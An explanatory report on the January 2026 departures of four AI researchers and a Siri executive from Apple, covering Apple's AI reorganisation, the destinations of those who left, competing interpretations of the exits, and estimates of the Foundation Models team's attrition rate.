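# The departure of four AI researchers and a senior Siri executive from Apple in January 2026

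## Who left Apple in January 2026, and from which teams

Apple lost at least four AI researchers and a senior executive of its voice assistant, Siri, in the weeks before 30 January 2026. The researchers were Yinfei Yang, Haoxuan You, Bailin Wang and Zirui Wang, and the executive was Stuart Bowers. Bloomberg first reported the departures that day in *Apple Loses More AI Researchers and Siri Executive in New Exits* (2026).

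Yang left to start a company. Haoxuan You joined Meta's "superintelligence" research group (the term means AI well beyond human ability), and Bailin Wang went to Meta to work on recommendations, the software that picks what users see next. Zirui Wang and Bowers joined Google DeepMind, which was by then helping Apple build the models for a new Siri. The January departures followed a series of others that had begun the previous summer.

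### How the moves became known

None of the companies had announced the moves. Most of what the public knows about them comes from one article by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, reprinted in full by outlets such as The Star as *Apple loses more AI researchers and a Siri executive in latest departures* (2026). Gurman attributed the information about Yang, Haoxuan You and Bailin Wang to "people familiar with the matter", who did not want to be named because the moves were still private. He gave no source for the destinations of Zirui Wang and Bowers, though the same people may well have supplied them.

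Other outlets retold the story within hours. MacDailyNews' *Latest blow to Apple* (2026) and Chance Miller's *Apple loses more AI researchers, Siri exec to Google and Meta*, on the Apple news site 9to5Mac, both rely on Gurman's article and add no sources of their own, so they don't independently confirm it.

Spokespeople for Apple, Google and Meta declined to comment for the original article, as The Star's reprint shows. One version in circulation says Apple responded by restating its investment in AI, but the reprint contains no such statement.

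Other sources support two parts of Gurman's account. Bailin Wang's web page describes a job at Apple pretraining foundation models, which fits what Gurman wrote about the team Wang left. The page predates the move, so it doesn't confirm where Wang went. Yang's name appears on the website of a start-up, discussed below. Gurman is the only source for the other four destinations.

### The Foundation Models team and the Siri team

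Apple launched Siri, which answers spoken requests on iPhones and other Apple devices, in 2011, more than a decade before today's chatbots became popular. In June 2024 it announced Apple Intelligence, its name for the AI features in its operating systems. Some of those features were improvements to Siri, including the ability to draw on a user's own data when answering. Apple advertised the improvements on television for months to sell the iPhone 16, although they were not ready, and in March 2025 it delayed them again. This history comes from another Bloomberg article, which Deccan Chronicle reprinted as *Apple Shuffles AI Executive Ranks in Bid to Turn Around Siri*.

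Features like these need a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of text and often pictures. This takes much more computing than adapting the model to a task such as summarising a message or describing a photograph. Apple's Foundation Models team, which staff abbreviate to AFM, builds the company's own foundation models.

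The team's members work on different stages of model development. Bailin Wang worked on pretraining and was particularly interested in making models more efficient so that they can reason over long inputs. Bowen Pan, a research scientist on the team, lists multimodal models (models that handle more than one kind of input, such as text and images) and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as research topics. Haoxuan You worked on joining vision and language, and had earlier been an intern at Apple, where Yang, another of the four who left, was one of three mentors.

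The Siri team has groups for speech, language understanding, performance and user experience. iClarified's *Mike Rockwell is Overhauling Siri's Leadership Team* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that in the spring of 2025 Siri ran on two separate systems. One handled basic tasks, and the other handled newer functions using a large language model (LLM), the type of model behind chatbots. Apple planned to merge the two into a single LLM-based system, which would make conversation with Siri more natural, but it did not expect to finish quickly.

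The two teams depend on each other, since an LLM-based Siri needs a good model to run on. But when Foundation Models researchers leave, Apple loses knowledge of how to train a model, whereas when a Siri manager leaves, it loses knowledge of one old and complicated product and some of the authority to change it. Gurman's article blurs this distinction once by placing "the recent departures" in the Foundation Models team, which can only mean the four researchers, since Bowers worked on Siri.

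### Who answered to whom

John Giannandrea ran both kinds of work until March 2025. He had been one of Google's most senior executives, in charge of search and AI, before Apple hired him in 2018 to run its AI work. He took over Siri the same year, becoming the fourth executive to run it. Scott Forstall, a software executive, ran it at its launch in 2011, Eddy Cue, the head of services, took over in 2012, and Craig Federighi, the head of software, followed in 2017. Bloomberg acknowledged in the Deccan Chronicle reprint that Siri's engineering and quality problems predated Giannandrea. He had some success elsewhere, recruiting well-regarded researchers and bringing Apple's scattered AI groups into one division.

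On 20 March 2025 Apple told its employees that Mike Rockwell, who had created the Vision Pro headset, would take over Siri and report to Federighi. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Tim Cook, then the chief executive, had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to turn AI work into products. Rockwell had no record as a leader in AI, but he had brought a very difficult device to market, and for years he had been telling Apple's senior vice presidents how he would overhaul Siri.

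A month later Rockwell replaced much of the management he had inherited. MacRumors' *Siri Management Team Gets Overhaul After Apple Intelligence Failure* (2025) lists the new managers as Ranjit Desai for engineering, Olivier Gutknecht for the user experience, and Nate Begeman for the underlying architecture, all from the Vision Pro's software group, together with Tom Duffy from the group that works on the core of Apple's operating systems.

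Giannandrea's organisation kept shrinking. In April 2025 Apple decided to move its robotics team out of it and into the hardware division under John Ternus, whom Apple named as its next chief executive a year later. *Apple to strip secret robotics unit from AI chief* (Gurman, 2025) reported that Giannandrea had lost hundreds of engineers in a few months. He still ran most of Apple's AI work, and Gurman's sources presented the change as a chance for his group to concentrate on the underlying models. As a result, for the rest of 2025 the people who built Apple's models and the Siri team, which most needed a good one, reported to different senior vice presidents.

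That arrangement ended on 1 December 2025, when Apple (2025) announced that Giannandrea was stepping down and would stay on as an adviser until he retired in the spring. It also named Amar Subramanya vice president of AI, reporting to Federighi. Subramanya had spent 16 years at Google, where his last role was head of engineering for the assistant built on Gemini, Google's family of AI models, before joining Microsoft. At Apple he took charge of the foundation models, machine-learning research, and AI safety and evaluation. Giannandrea's remaining teams went to Cue and to Sabih Khan, another senior executive.

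Apple called this a retirement, and Cook thanked Giannandrea for his work. Bloomberg's *Apple AI Head John Giannandrea to Leave After Chaotic Stint* (2025), published the same day, instead treats the exit as the end of a troubled tenure in which Apple arrived two years late to generative AI. In the January article, Gurman wrote that Cook had "relieved" him of his duties. Bloomberg's version is more believable, because press releases are a poor guide to why executives leave and Apple had already taken Siri and robotics away from Giannandrea that spring, but nobody involved has confirmed it by name. The two accounts agree on who got which team, which matters more here.

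The Foundation Models team had also changed leaders. Ruoming Pang left for Meta in the summer of 2025, and the AI researcher Zhifeng Chen replaced him. Daphne Luong, a former Google executive, oversaw the team until the end of 2025. Apple then sidelined her along with Giannandrea. In January 2026 she was still at the company and still reported to Giannandrea, but had no operational responsibilities. Chen now reported to Subramanya.

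| Period | Siri | Foundation Models team |
|---|---|---|
| Up to March 2025 | Giannandrea's organisation | Giannandrea's organisation |
| March to December 2025 | Rockwell, under Federighi | Pang, then Chen, in Giannandrea's organisation |
| From December 2025 | Rockwell, under Federighi | Chen, under Subramanya, under Federighi |

Every layer of management between the four researchers and Cook had changed in about half a year. Bowers, by contrast, reported through Rockwell to Federighi from the spring of 2025 until he left.

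### Stuart Bowers

Bowers worked on cars before Siri. He led the team behind Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, until the middle of 2019. He joined Apple at the end of 2020 and worked on software for its self-driving car, a secretive project codenamed Titan that changed leaders often. When Apple hired another Autopilot veteran, Christopher Moore, in 2021, Moore reported to Bowers, according to the Bloomberg story on which Autoblog's *Apple hires Tesla Autopilot software director* (2021) is based. Bowers became one of the project's top leaders before Apple cancelled it.

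He then became one of the managers responsible for turning Siri around. When Rockwell reorganized Siri's management in April 2025, he demoted or replaced other managers from the old regime but gave Bowers a bigger job, covering data and how Siri decides what to do with a user's request. (David Winarsky, another existing manager, got a new group for voice and speech.) Siri had two separate systems, so Bowers's job presumably included how to choose which one should handle a given request, and the job would have become more important as Apple tried to merge them. Apple was therefore losing someone whose responsibilities the new leadership had expanded less than a year earlier.

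Bowers's exact title is less certain. The full text of Gurman's article calls him a "top Siri executive" and "one of the company's most senior executives working on Siri" but doesn't give his rank. iClarified's *Apple Loses Top Siri Executive and More AI Researchers to Google* (2026), a summary that appeared the next day, calls him "a vice president". That title may have come from another source or been a guess based on Gurman's description, so the evidence supports only "senior Siri executive".

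Gurman wrote only that Bowers had left for Google DeepMind, a large laboratory that does many things besides Gemini. Miller wrote that Bowers would work on the Gemini models there, which is plausible, and noted the irony that Apple was about to build its new Siri on Gemini.

### Yinfei Yang and Elorian

Yang left to start Elorian, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, that builds AI models for reasoning about images. Gurman did not name the company. Some accounts connect Yang with a different start-up, Trajectory, but Elorian's launch page, *Building the foundation of visual reasoning*, lists Yang in a team of twelve. Fast Company Middle East's *This new AI model thinks in images, not just words* (2026) identifies Yang, "the former Apple machine-learning researcher", as a co-founder with Andrew Dai.

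Dai is the company's chief executive and public face. He spent 14 years at Google Brain and DeepMind, where he led the work on data for Gemini. He told Fast Company Middle East that he left partly because Google had concentrated its computing power on a few areas, such as writing code, so less was available for research on visual reasoning. His complaint was about Google and isn't evidence of why Yang left Apple.

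Elorian announced its plans on 9 April 2026, ten weeks after the news of Yang's exit. Bloomberg's *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup* (2026) reported funding of $55 million and a valuation of $300 million. The law firm WSGR, which advised Elorian on the deal, lists Striker Ventures, Menlo Ventures and Altimeter as the lead investors. The chip maker Nvidia also invested, as did Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and Dai's former boss. This is a modest start for the field. Physical Intelligence, which builds models for robots, was valued at $5.6 billion the previous November.

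Elorian's founders argue that a typical multimodal model first translates an image into language and then reasons about the words, losing whatever the words failed to capture. The loss hardly matters for a photograph of a dog on a beach, but it matters a good deal for an engineering drawing or the wordless diagrams that come with IKEA furniture, which Dai likes to cite because people can follow them and AI models cannot. Elorian's approach is to train models that keep working with the image itself while they reason, and the company expects uses in engineering design, robotics, medicine and satellite image analysis.

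Elorian released its first model, Glimpse, on 16 October 2026. The fullest description is in Chinese, in *Elorian AI 推首款模型 Glimpse AI 圖像推理突破僅理解限制* (林, 2026). Glimpse has what Elorian calls a visual scratch space. While reasoning, it can repeatedly go back to the original picture or video, crop out a detail for a closer look, or run code to analyse what is there. A small team built it with a few hundred graphics processors, far fewer than the leading laboratories use, and it beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 Astra at reasoning about scientific charts and captioning short videos. It costs $0.60 per million input tokens (the small chunks into which a model divides its input) and $3 per million output tokens.

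It is unclear how new the method is. 林 points out that OpenAI gave its o-series models a similar ability to crop and zoom in 2025. A model that crops pictures and runs code also sounds less radical than the one Fast Company Middle East described earlier, which would form a detailed three-dimensional map of a scene and simulate how its parts would move. Elorian may still build such a model. It aims to have the world's best visual reasoning model by 2027 and hopes eventually to control robots with it.

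## Three views of what the departures meant

Commentators drew three conclusions from Apple's losses. Some thought Apple was losing people it could not easily replace, and that each exit made the next more likely. Others saw ordinary turnover in a competitive job market that got more press attention because the company was Apple. A few thought the losses hardly mattered, because Apple's strengths are its devices, operating systems and distribution, and it can buy models from other companies. Most of these arguments developed in the second half of 2025, before the January departures, and some were about executives rather than researchers.

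### The brain drain

Gurman made this case over seven months of reporting. When Ruoming Pang left the Foundation Models team for Meta, Gurman wrote in *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta's hiring spree* (2025) that this "could be the start of a string of exits". His sources had told him that several engineers were telling colleagues they would soon leave too. Three weeks later he reported the team's fourth loss to Meta in a month. By December, in *Apple rocked by executive departures* (2025), he described a "broader collapse" in Apple's AI organisation, with low morale and executives worried enough to tell human resources to work harder at keeping people. In his January article, which The Star reprinted, he wrote of an "exodus" and an "ongoing drain of top talent".

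This reasoning starts from a shortage of experienced people. Aaron Sines, who directs AI recruiting at Razoroo, told the Financial Times in August 2025 that only "a thousand, maybe two thousand people in the world" had real experience of developing and deploying foundation models. Apple can normally pay to replace an engineer, but if Sines is right, most of the candidates already work for competitors that badly want to keep them. Graig Paglieri, who runs the recruiting group Randstad Digital, told the same newspaper that companies were now pursuing such people as intensely as they once pursued acquisitions.

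Replacing someone also takes time, so even a vacancy that Apple eventually fills well could delay its AI work. Wamsi Mohan, an analyst at Bank of America, thought Apple had little time to spare. He called the pace of AI development outside Apple "blistering" and warned that a slower approach could leave the company far behind what users expect.

One exit leads to another partly because people follow colleagues they trust. According to the Bloomberg report quoted in MacDailyNews' *Brain drain* (2025), most of the team's engineers had reported directly to Pang, who had also set much of its research direction. A former boss who has moved to Meta knows which of them are good and can tell them what working there is like. Mark Lee, Bowen Zhang and Shuang Ma went from Pang's team to Meta that summer, and Haoxuan You followed some months later.

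This suggests that Pang recruited people, but doesn't prove it. Tom Gunter, Pang's deputy, left Apple the month before Pang did, though Gunter is often counted among the followers. Meta was also making large offers across the industry, so it would probably have approached some of these people anyway.

The exits also weakened the management that Apple was relying on to steady the team. Under Zhifeng Chen, Pang's successor, Apple planned to add a layer of managers between the engineers and the head of the group. People close to the team told Gurman that four people were likely to get these jobs, including Zirui Wang. Wang left less than seven months later. It is unclear whether Wang ever became a manager, but Apple had lost someone whom colleagues thought capable of the job.

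Departures also affect how outsiders see a company. Five months before the January departures, Sines told the Financial Times that Pang's move signalled "a crisis of confidence around what is to come", and that many of Razoroo's clients had concluded it was "open season" on Apple. He had also seen a surge of AI researchers looking into new jobs after they read about Pang's pay. Sines finds jobs for AI staff, so he is in a good position to hear about such changes but also has an interest in reporting them.

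In 9to5Mac's *Senior AI researchers desert Apple amid 'a crisis of confidence'*, Ben Lovejoy wrote that pessimism about Apple's AI could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". If the best people leave because they think Apple is too far behind, Apple loses the people it needs to catch up. Gurman reported that outsourcing had also become a worry for employees who worked on large language models. If Apple's own models are weak, it has more reason to use another company's, and the people who build its models have less reason to stay.

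The severity of such a loop depends on how many further exits each departure causes. Suppose ten people leave for their own reasons, and every two departures prompt one more on average. The ten prompt five more, those five prompt two or three, and eventually about twenty people leave in total. If each departure prompted at least one more, the exits would continue until hardly anyone was left. Nobody has measured this rate for Apple, but the brain-drain argument works even if it is fairly modest, because the team was small and a few extra losses would hurt.

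Dave Lee, a Bloomberg columnist, described an exodus of a different group, Apple's executives. In *Apple's Talent Exodus Complicates Cook's Eventual Exit*, Lee (2025) joked that Apple is hard to ditch unless you are one of its executives. His examples were the design executive Alan Dye, who had just left for Meta, Giannandrea, and Jeff Williams, the retiring chief operating officer. The column appeared on 4 December 2025, before the January departures, but it belongs with this view because Lee treated the exits as a connected problem with consequences for who runs Apple next. A researcher wondering whether to stay would also have noticed how many senior people were leaving, though this is an inference and not Lee's argument.

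### Ordinary turnover

AppleInsider, a news site about Apple, answered Gurman on the day his January article came out, arguing that Apple was seeing "about Silicon Valley-average churn" among its AI engineers and that the latest departures, including Bowers's, were no exception. People in the technology industry change jobs often, especially when companies such as Meta and Google are recruiting hard. AI was the most heavily recruited field.

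The site then argued that Apple's way of working limits the damage. A research laboratory depends on a few people with ideas, whereas Apple's AI work mostly turns research into features that run reliably on an enormous number of devices. Organisations like that expect staff to come and go. Some researchers prefer open-ended experiments and will leave to do them elsewhere, which AppleInsider regarded as a drawback Apple has long accepted. It pointed out that people had also doubted Apple Maps and the Mac's switch to Apple's own chips, and that both turned out well. By this reasoning, Siri should be judged by steady improvement over several software releases, and a few resignations in one month are little guide to that.

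When Pang left, AppleInsider criticized the press for a "doom cycle" that treats every departure or disgruntled employee as a sign of deeper trouble, even though big companies always have turnover. It said much of the coverage was hearsay from anonymous tipsters. It also offered ordinary reasons for leaving: Apple is secretive and hard to work for, it pays less than some competitors, and AI engineers like to publish their work.

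The following month, in a more worried article, AppleInsider noted that departures are much easier to spot than new hires. The press reports it when a well-known researcher joins Meta, but probably nobody outside Apple notices when the company hires three capable people from a university. Anyone who counts exits from news reports will therefore see a shrinking team, even if the team is stable.

Gurman's and AppleInsider's claims both depend on how Apple compares with its rivals, but as of 30 January neither had made that comparison. Gurman received a fair complaint that he gave no figures for other companies. His January article counts Apple's recent losses, but without those figures a reader can't tell whether the count is high. AppleInsider called Apple's churn average without giving a figure for Apple or for Silicon Valley, and in its August article it had said that it wasn't clear whether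 the departures were at the normal rate.

There was some evidence that other laboratories were losing people too. On the day of Pang's exit, Gurman also reported that Meta had hired Yuanzhi Li from OpenAI and Anton Bakhtin from Anthropic. The Financial Times, in the article that quotes Sines, reported that Microsoft had taken more than 20 AI employees from Google DeepMind. The three laboratories that lost people were among the field's leaders, so losing researchers isn't by itself a sign of falling behind.

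These cases also suggest another explanation for the string of exits. If a few rich companies start bidding for the same kind of researcher in the same summer, people will leave several laboratories at about the same time and seem to be following one another. In the arithmetic above, each departure might prompt almost no others. A bidding war should cause departures across the industry and then ease off when the bidders have hired enough people, while departures that prompt one another inside Apple could continue after the bidding slows.

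*Apple's leadership exodus isn't a crisis. It's just smart transition planning* (2025), an opinion piece from the business magazine Inc. carried by The Star, made a similar argument about executives. It argued that Apple's top ranks are normally so stable that a handful of exits looks alarming when it is really "pretty normal", and that a chief executive preparing to step down should want senior colleagues who are thinking of leaving to do so before the successor arrives. Gurman had conceded part of this, writing that some of the exits simply reflected executives nearing retirement age. But the argument doesn't apply as well to the Foundation Models team, because planning for a general counsel to retire before a new chief executive starts makes much more sense than planning for researchers to join Meta.

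### Strength in the platform

One view is that Apple would be fine even if it really was losing unusual numbers of good researchers. Most people use AI through a phone or a computer, and Apple decides how an assistant is built into the ones it sells. Several companies can supply a strong model, but none can easily get a central place on the iPhone without Apple's agreement. If this is right, Apple can buy what the departing researchers knew how to make, and it already has what it can't buy, which is control over how AI is built into its devices.

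AppleInsider made much of this argument in its January article. It wrote that Apple still controls the operating system, the assistant, the hardware that speeds up AI, and distribution. Competitors can outbid Apple for individual researchers, but they can't put a feature on hundreds of millions of devices at once. In July 2025, AppleInsider had argued that Apple's power comes from its range of products and doesn't depend on any one person or technology, including AI. It also looked forward to outside models running on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI requests that are too demanding for the device. The hosts of a podcast on the TWiT network, discussing the departures from Apple, similarly thought the company was not falling behind for now, because most of its advantage was in hardware, software and long-term planning.

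AppleInsider did not go as far as saying that Apple could do without its model researchers. That conclusion also requires assuming that good models will stay available from more than one seller, on terms Apple can accept, and that a bought model will work about as well in Apple's products as one designed for them.

Remarks by Apple's managers support the starting point. On 29 January 2026, the day before the news of the departures, Tim Cook told financial analysts that Apple's products were "far and away the best platforms in the world for AI", and gave much of the credit to the chips Apple designs (transcript in *This is Tim*, Snell 2026). More than 2.5 billion Apple devices were in use, and iPhone revenue for the quarter had risen 23% to a record $85.3 billion, so Apple's troubles with AI were not visibly putting off its customers. When an analyst asked how Apple would make money from AI,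 Cook answered that building it into the operating system "creates great value" and opens up opportunities across products and services. Apple evidently hoped to make money from AI by making its devices and services more attractive, and it may not matter much for that purpose who trained the model.

Cook came closest to the platform view in July, on his last such call as chief executive. He said Apple had made "the world's best hardware to experience AI", whether customers used Apple's own AI or "third-party offerings" (transcript in Snell, 2026, *One last time, this is Tim*). Apple gets paid for the hardware in both cases.

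Other remarks support this view less than they first appear to. Fortune (2026) reported that on the July call Cook described running some requests on the device as "sort of a competitive weapon". He was talking only about on-device processing, which in January still relied on Apple's own models, so Apple needed people who could build them. In January he had also told analysts that Apple would "independently continue to do some of our own stuff" alongside its work with Google. On that call Kevan Parekh, the chief financial officer, said Apple invests in core technologies such as chips and modems because they set its products apart and give it "more control over our roadmap". His reasoning could also support building its own foundation models, if those count as a core technology. None of these statements was about the departures, and neither executive said that Apple could lose model researchers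 without harm.

Apple's choices about whom to try hardest to keep may be better evidence. When Johny Srouji, the head of its chip work, told Cook that he was thinking of leaving, Apple kept him with a very large pay package and a much bigger job, according to The Star's *Apple's new CEO faces talent-retention test* (2026). The Foundation Models team had received only marginal raises in the summer of 2025. The comparison is imperfect, since one would expect a company to do more for a senior vice president than for a researcher. Still, the difference is roughly what one would expect if Apple thought its chips were harder to replace than its language models.

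By the end of August 2026, Apple's hardware appeared to be attracting AI companies as well as consumers. Tech Brew's *The Ternus era*, published the day before John Ternus took over from Cook, reported that AI developers were buying Apple computers to train and run models locally. OpenAI, which had hired many of Apple's former employees, had bought tens of thousands of Macs. The newsletter still called Apple's losses a "talent bleed" and described a serious problem keeping people, but said Apple's strategy might win anyway.

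### Four questions that separate the views

The three views differ mainly on how large the loss was, why people left, whether Apple needs its own large models, and how the exits affected Siri. People who hold each view would give roughly the following answers.

| Question | Brain drain | Ordinary turnover | Platform strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large was the loss? | Large for the team, and above the rate at rivals | About the same as at rivals | Possibly large, but not important |
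| Why did people leave? | Mostly problems at Apple, made worse by earlier exits | Mostly outside offers and personal plans | No firm prediction, though researchers may want work that Apple's products don't require |
| Does Apple need its own large models? | Yes, at least in the long run | No firm prediction, since Apple could replace the people who build them | No, as long as it can buy good ones |
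| What happened to Siri? | More delays or a weaker product | Little effect from the exits | A good product built on bought models |

Of the possible tests, the new Siri's performance is the easiest to misread. Apple had already chosen Google's models for it when news of the departures broke, so a successful launch could show that the platform argument was right but would be little evidence of whether Apple could still build a comparable model itself. A bad launch would also be ambiguous, because Siri had been late and unreliable long before these five people left. The platform argument covers only the four researchers, since a model bought from Google would not replace Bowers.

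## How large Apple's losses were, against its team and its rivals

Press reports name 22 people who left Apple's AI groups between January 2025 and January 2026, 15 of them from the Foundation Models team. Those 15 departures amount to an annual loss of between 14% and 28% of the team, depending on its size. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, since some exits never made the news. Based on figures for other laboratories, Anthropic appears to have kept its researchers much better than Apple did, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have had losses closer to Apple's.

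### The departures on record

The table below covers researchers, engineers and managers who worked on AI. It excludes hardware and design staff, such as the head of the Vision Pro headset, who is reportedly leaving for OpenAI (Moon, 2026, *Apple executive in charge of Vision Pro is reportedly leaving for OpenAI*). It also excludes people who lost their jobs, such as the Siri staff Apple reportedly cut (Levytam, 2026, *Apple Reportedly Cuts Siri Jobs Tied to Older Infrastructure*). Each date is when the person left or, if no report gives that date, when the departure was reported.

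| Date | Who | Work at Apple | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Mario Srouji | Robotics research | Archer Aviation |
| By August 2025 | Brandon McKinzie, Dian Ang Yap | Foundation Models team | OpenAI |
| June 2025 | Liutong Zhou | Machine learning | Cohere |
| June 2025 | Tom Gunter | Foundation Models team | A start-up, then Meta |
| July 2025 | Ruoming Pang, Mark Lee, Bowen Zhang | Foundation Models team | Meta |
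| July 2025 | Floris Weers | Foundation Models team | An unnamed start-up |
| By August 2025 | Shuang Ma | Foundation Models team | Meta |
| August 2025 | Frank Chu | Cloud infrastructure, training and search | Meta |
| By September 2025 | Yun Zhu | Not reported | Meta |
| September 2025 | Jian Zhang | Robotics research | Meta |
| September 2025 | John Peebles, Nan Du | Foundation Models team | OpenAI |
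| September 2025 | Zhao Meng | Foundation Models team | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Ke Yang | AI web search for Siri | Meta |
| January 2026 | Haoxuan You, Bailin Wang | Foundation Models team | Meta |
| January 2026 | Zirui Wang | Foundation Models team | Google DeepMind |
| January 2026 | Yinfei Yang | Foundation Models team | Elorian |
| January 2026 | Stuart Bowers | Siri | Google DeepMind |

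Nine of the earliest names come from an August 2025 Financial Times article, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Apple hit by string of departures in AI talent war*. The article reported "around a dozen" exits since the start of 2025 and mentioned hires by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, so the table probably omits a few people from this period.

Bloomberg reported the four exits of early September, as cited in 9to5Mac's *Apple’s AI exodus continues with four new deflections*. Meta confirmed that it had hired Jian Zhang, according to The Japan Times, making his one of the few moves an employer has acknowledged. Reports of the other three exits rely on unnamed sources. Zhang worked on robots, but his research group was separate from the robotics product team in Apple's hardware division, according to heise online's *This time also a robot expert*. He and Mario Srouji, a former member of the group and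 the son of Apple's chip chief, therefore belong in a count of AI staff.

Yun Zhu is the least certain entry. MacTech's *The exodus from Apple’s artificial intelligence team continues* (2025) lists Zhu among seven people whom Meta had hired from Apple's AI groups, but gives no job or date for Zhu. It omits Shuang Ma, whom the Financial Times included.

Ke Yang had led Apple's Answers, Knowledge and Information team for only a few weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Apple’s Head of ChatGPT-Like AI Search Effort to Leave for Meta* (2025). The team was teaching Siri to answer questions using the web. Benoit Dupin took over the team, according to AppleInsider.

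Half of the 22 went to Meta, four to OpenAI and two to Google DeepMind. The other five went to Anthropic, Cohere, Archer Aviation and two start-ups.

The press does not appear to have named any other AI researcher leaving Apple between February and November 2026. Bloomberg's *Apple’s New CEO Will Need to Stave Off Exodus of Top Talent* (2026) still described a wave of exits that April, among executives and rank-and-file engineers. The later rumours in AppleInsider's *Siri AI chief may step down as more Apple departures are rumored* (2026) centred on a manager, Mike Rockwell. Fewer researchers may have been leaving by then, or reporters may have lost interest in them once Apple had chosen Google's models for Siri.

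### How many people were on the team

In July 2025 Gurman wrote that Pang had been running a team of roughly 100 people. A month later the Financial Times put the "core" Foundation Models team at 50 to 60. The Information, a technology news site, described a team of a few dozen that had reached 40 researchers by 2024, according to a summary AppleInsider published after Pang left.

Departures can't explain the gap between Bloomberg's figure of 100 and the Financial Times's 50 to 60, because Apple had lost only about a dozen AI staff that year. The reporters most likely defined the team differently. The Financial Times probably counted mostly people who design and train large models, while Bloomberg probably also included many of those who prepare the data, keep the computers running, test the results or fit the models into products.

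Apple's technical report on its models, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), lists more than 100 contributors, including Pang, Yap, Peebles, Weers and Zirui Wang. The list doesn't show which team each person belonged to, and it may include people outside the models team, since a project that ends up in an operating system needs help from many groups.

Fortune (2025) wrote that Pang took "approximately 100 engineers" along to Meta, which is almost certainly a mistake. That would have been the whole team, but two months after Pang left, Bloomberg reported that the team had lost roughly ten members, including Pang. Fortune seems to have confused the number of people Pang managed with the number who left.

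The team size of 50 to 60 is probably better for judging how much expertise Apple lost. Most of the 15 team members in the table were researchers or senior engineers, so it makes sense to compare them with others who did that kind of work. The larger size is better for judging whether the whole team could keep going.

### The attrition rate

heise online's *Apple's AI team loses even more employees* reported that Apple's attrition rate had increased to twelve people, but twelve is a count. An attrition rate is the number of people who leave in a period divided by the size of the team, usually scaled to a full year. Twelve departures would be a smaller loss for a team of 100 than for a team of 50.

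The dozen departures reported by the Financial Times took place between January and early August 2025, a period of about seven months. Twelve people are 24% of a team of 50 and 20% of a team of 60, or about 41% and 34% at an annual rate. If the team had 100 people, the loss was 12%, or about 21% a year.

In January 2026 Gurman reported, in an article reprinted in The Star, that Apple had lost "well over a dozen" AI researchers in six months. A reasonable reading is 15, which would be 30% of a team of 50, 25% of a team of 60 or 15% of a team of 100. At the same pace, annual losses would be 60%, 50% and 30%. Each additional departure in those six months would add two to four percentage points to the annual rate.

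Rates like these are too high because they divide exits from all of Apple's AI groups by the size of one team. iClarified's *Apple Hit by 'Talent War' as a Dozen AI Researchers Join Rivals* (2025) makes the same mistake when it describes the dozen as members of the core team, since at least one of them, Liutong Zhou, appears to have worked elsewhere in machine learning. It is fairer to count only the people reported to have been on the Foundation Models team. The Financial Times article included eight of them, and seven more left in the six months before the January article.

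| Exits counted | Period | Yearly rate, team of 50 | Team of 60 | Team of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 12, from all AI groups | 7 months to August 2025 | 41% | 34% | 21% |
| 8 named team members | 7 months to August 2025 | 27% | 23% | 14% |
| 15 as a reading of "well over a dozen", from all AI groups | 6 months to January 2026 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 7 named team members | 6 months to January 2026 | 28% | 23% | 14% |
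| 15 named team members | 13 months to January 2026 | 28% | 23% | 14% |

The rows based on names show the team losing about 14 named members a year in both periods, so the pace hardly changed after Pang left. This counts against the strongest version of the brain-drain argument, because losses should have sped up if each exit prompted at least one more.

However, the departures came in bursts. At least five people left in June and July 2025, three more around the beginning of September, and four around January 2026. Either people following a former boss or a bidding war would fit this pattern equally well.

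The named departures are a minimum count. The list was nearly complete in early September 2025, when Bloomberg counted roughly ten departures. The table lists nine team members who left from June onwards, if Ma left then too. By October, Apple Must's *Meta’s money means another of Apple’s AI leaders just quit Cupertino* was reporting that around a dozen members had left that year, and the table lists eleven.

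The January count is harder to match. The table lists only eleven people besides Bowers who left between August 2025 and January 2026, fewer than "well over a dozen". Gurman may have known of several people he didn't name, or he may have used "six months" loosely. If he was counting from the start of July, Pang, Lee, Bowen Zhang, Weers and Ma bring the total to 16.

For the same reason, adding Gurman's figure to the Financial Times's could count those five people twice, since the two periods may overlap by a month. heise online ran into a similar problem when it concluded that the number of exits had tripled. It compared the Financial Times's dozen, which went back to January, with the four exits it already knew about, which had all happened since June or so.

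The Financial Times may have counted its 50 to 60 people after the eight had left. If so, and if Apple hadn't replaced them, the team began the year with 58 to 68 people. That would lower the 27% and 23% for the first period to about 24% and 20%. Scaling up to a year also means assuming that Apple refills the jobs as people leave. If it doesn't, the rates for named members fall by only another percentage point or two.

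Attrition rates don't account for who left. Gunter was one of the team's most senior engineers, and Mark Lee was the first person Pang had hired at Apple, according to 9to5Mac. Within about six weeks, the team lost its head (Pang), his deputy (Gunter) and Lee. The three make up 3% of a team of 100, but they must have known a great deal about why Apple's models were built as they were.

### People Apple hired

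Apple's hires matter as much as its losses, because a team that loses 14 people a year and hires 20 is growing. The public knows much less about the hires.

Neither Amar Subramanya, Apple's new vice president of AI, nor Lilian Rincon, the next widely reported hire, replaced the researchers who trained Apple's models. Rincon, previously a vice president at Google, joined in March 2026 to market and manage AI products, according to MacRumors' *Apple Brings On Google Shopping VP to Lead AI Marketing Push* (2026).

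Apple's largest known intake of AI staff came through an acquisition. On 29 January 2026, one day before news of the January departures, Globes' *Apple buys Israeli startup Q.ai* (2026) reported that Apple was buying Q.ai, which worked on imaging and machine learning. Q.ai had filed a patent application for a system that reads tiny movements of facial skin to recognise words mouthed or spoken very softly. All of its roughly 100 employees were to join Apple, according to PYMNTS.

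The Q.ai purchase brought in more than four times as many people as Apple lost in all the exits in the table. Comparing the two numbers would be misleading, though, because very few of Q.ai's people were likely to take over the pretraining of a language model. Johny Srouji, who ran hardware technologies, welcomed the deal on Apple's behalf, and PYMNTS expected the technology to be useful in devices such as AirPods.

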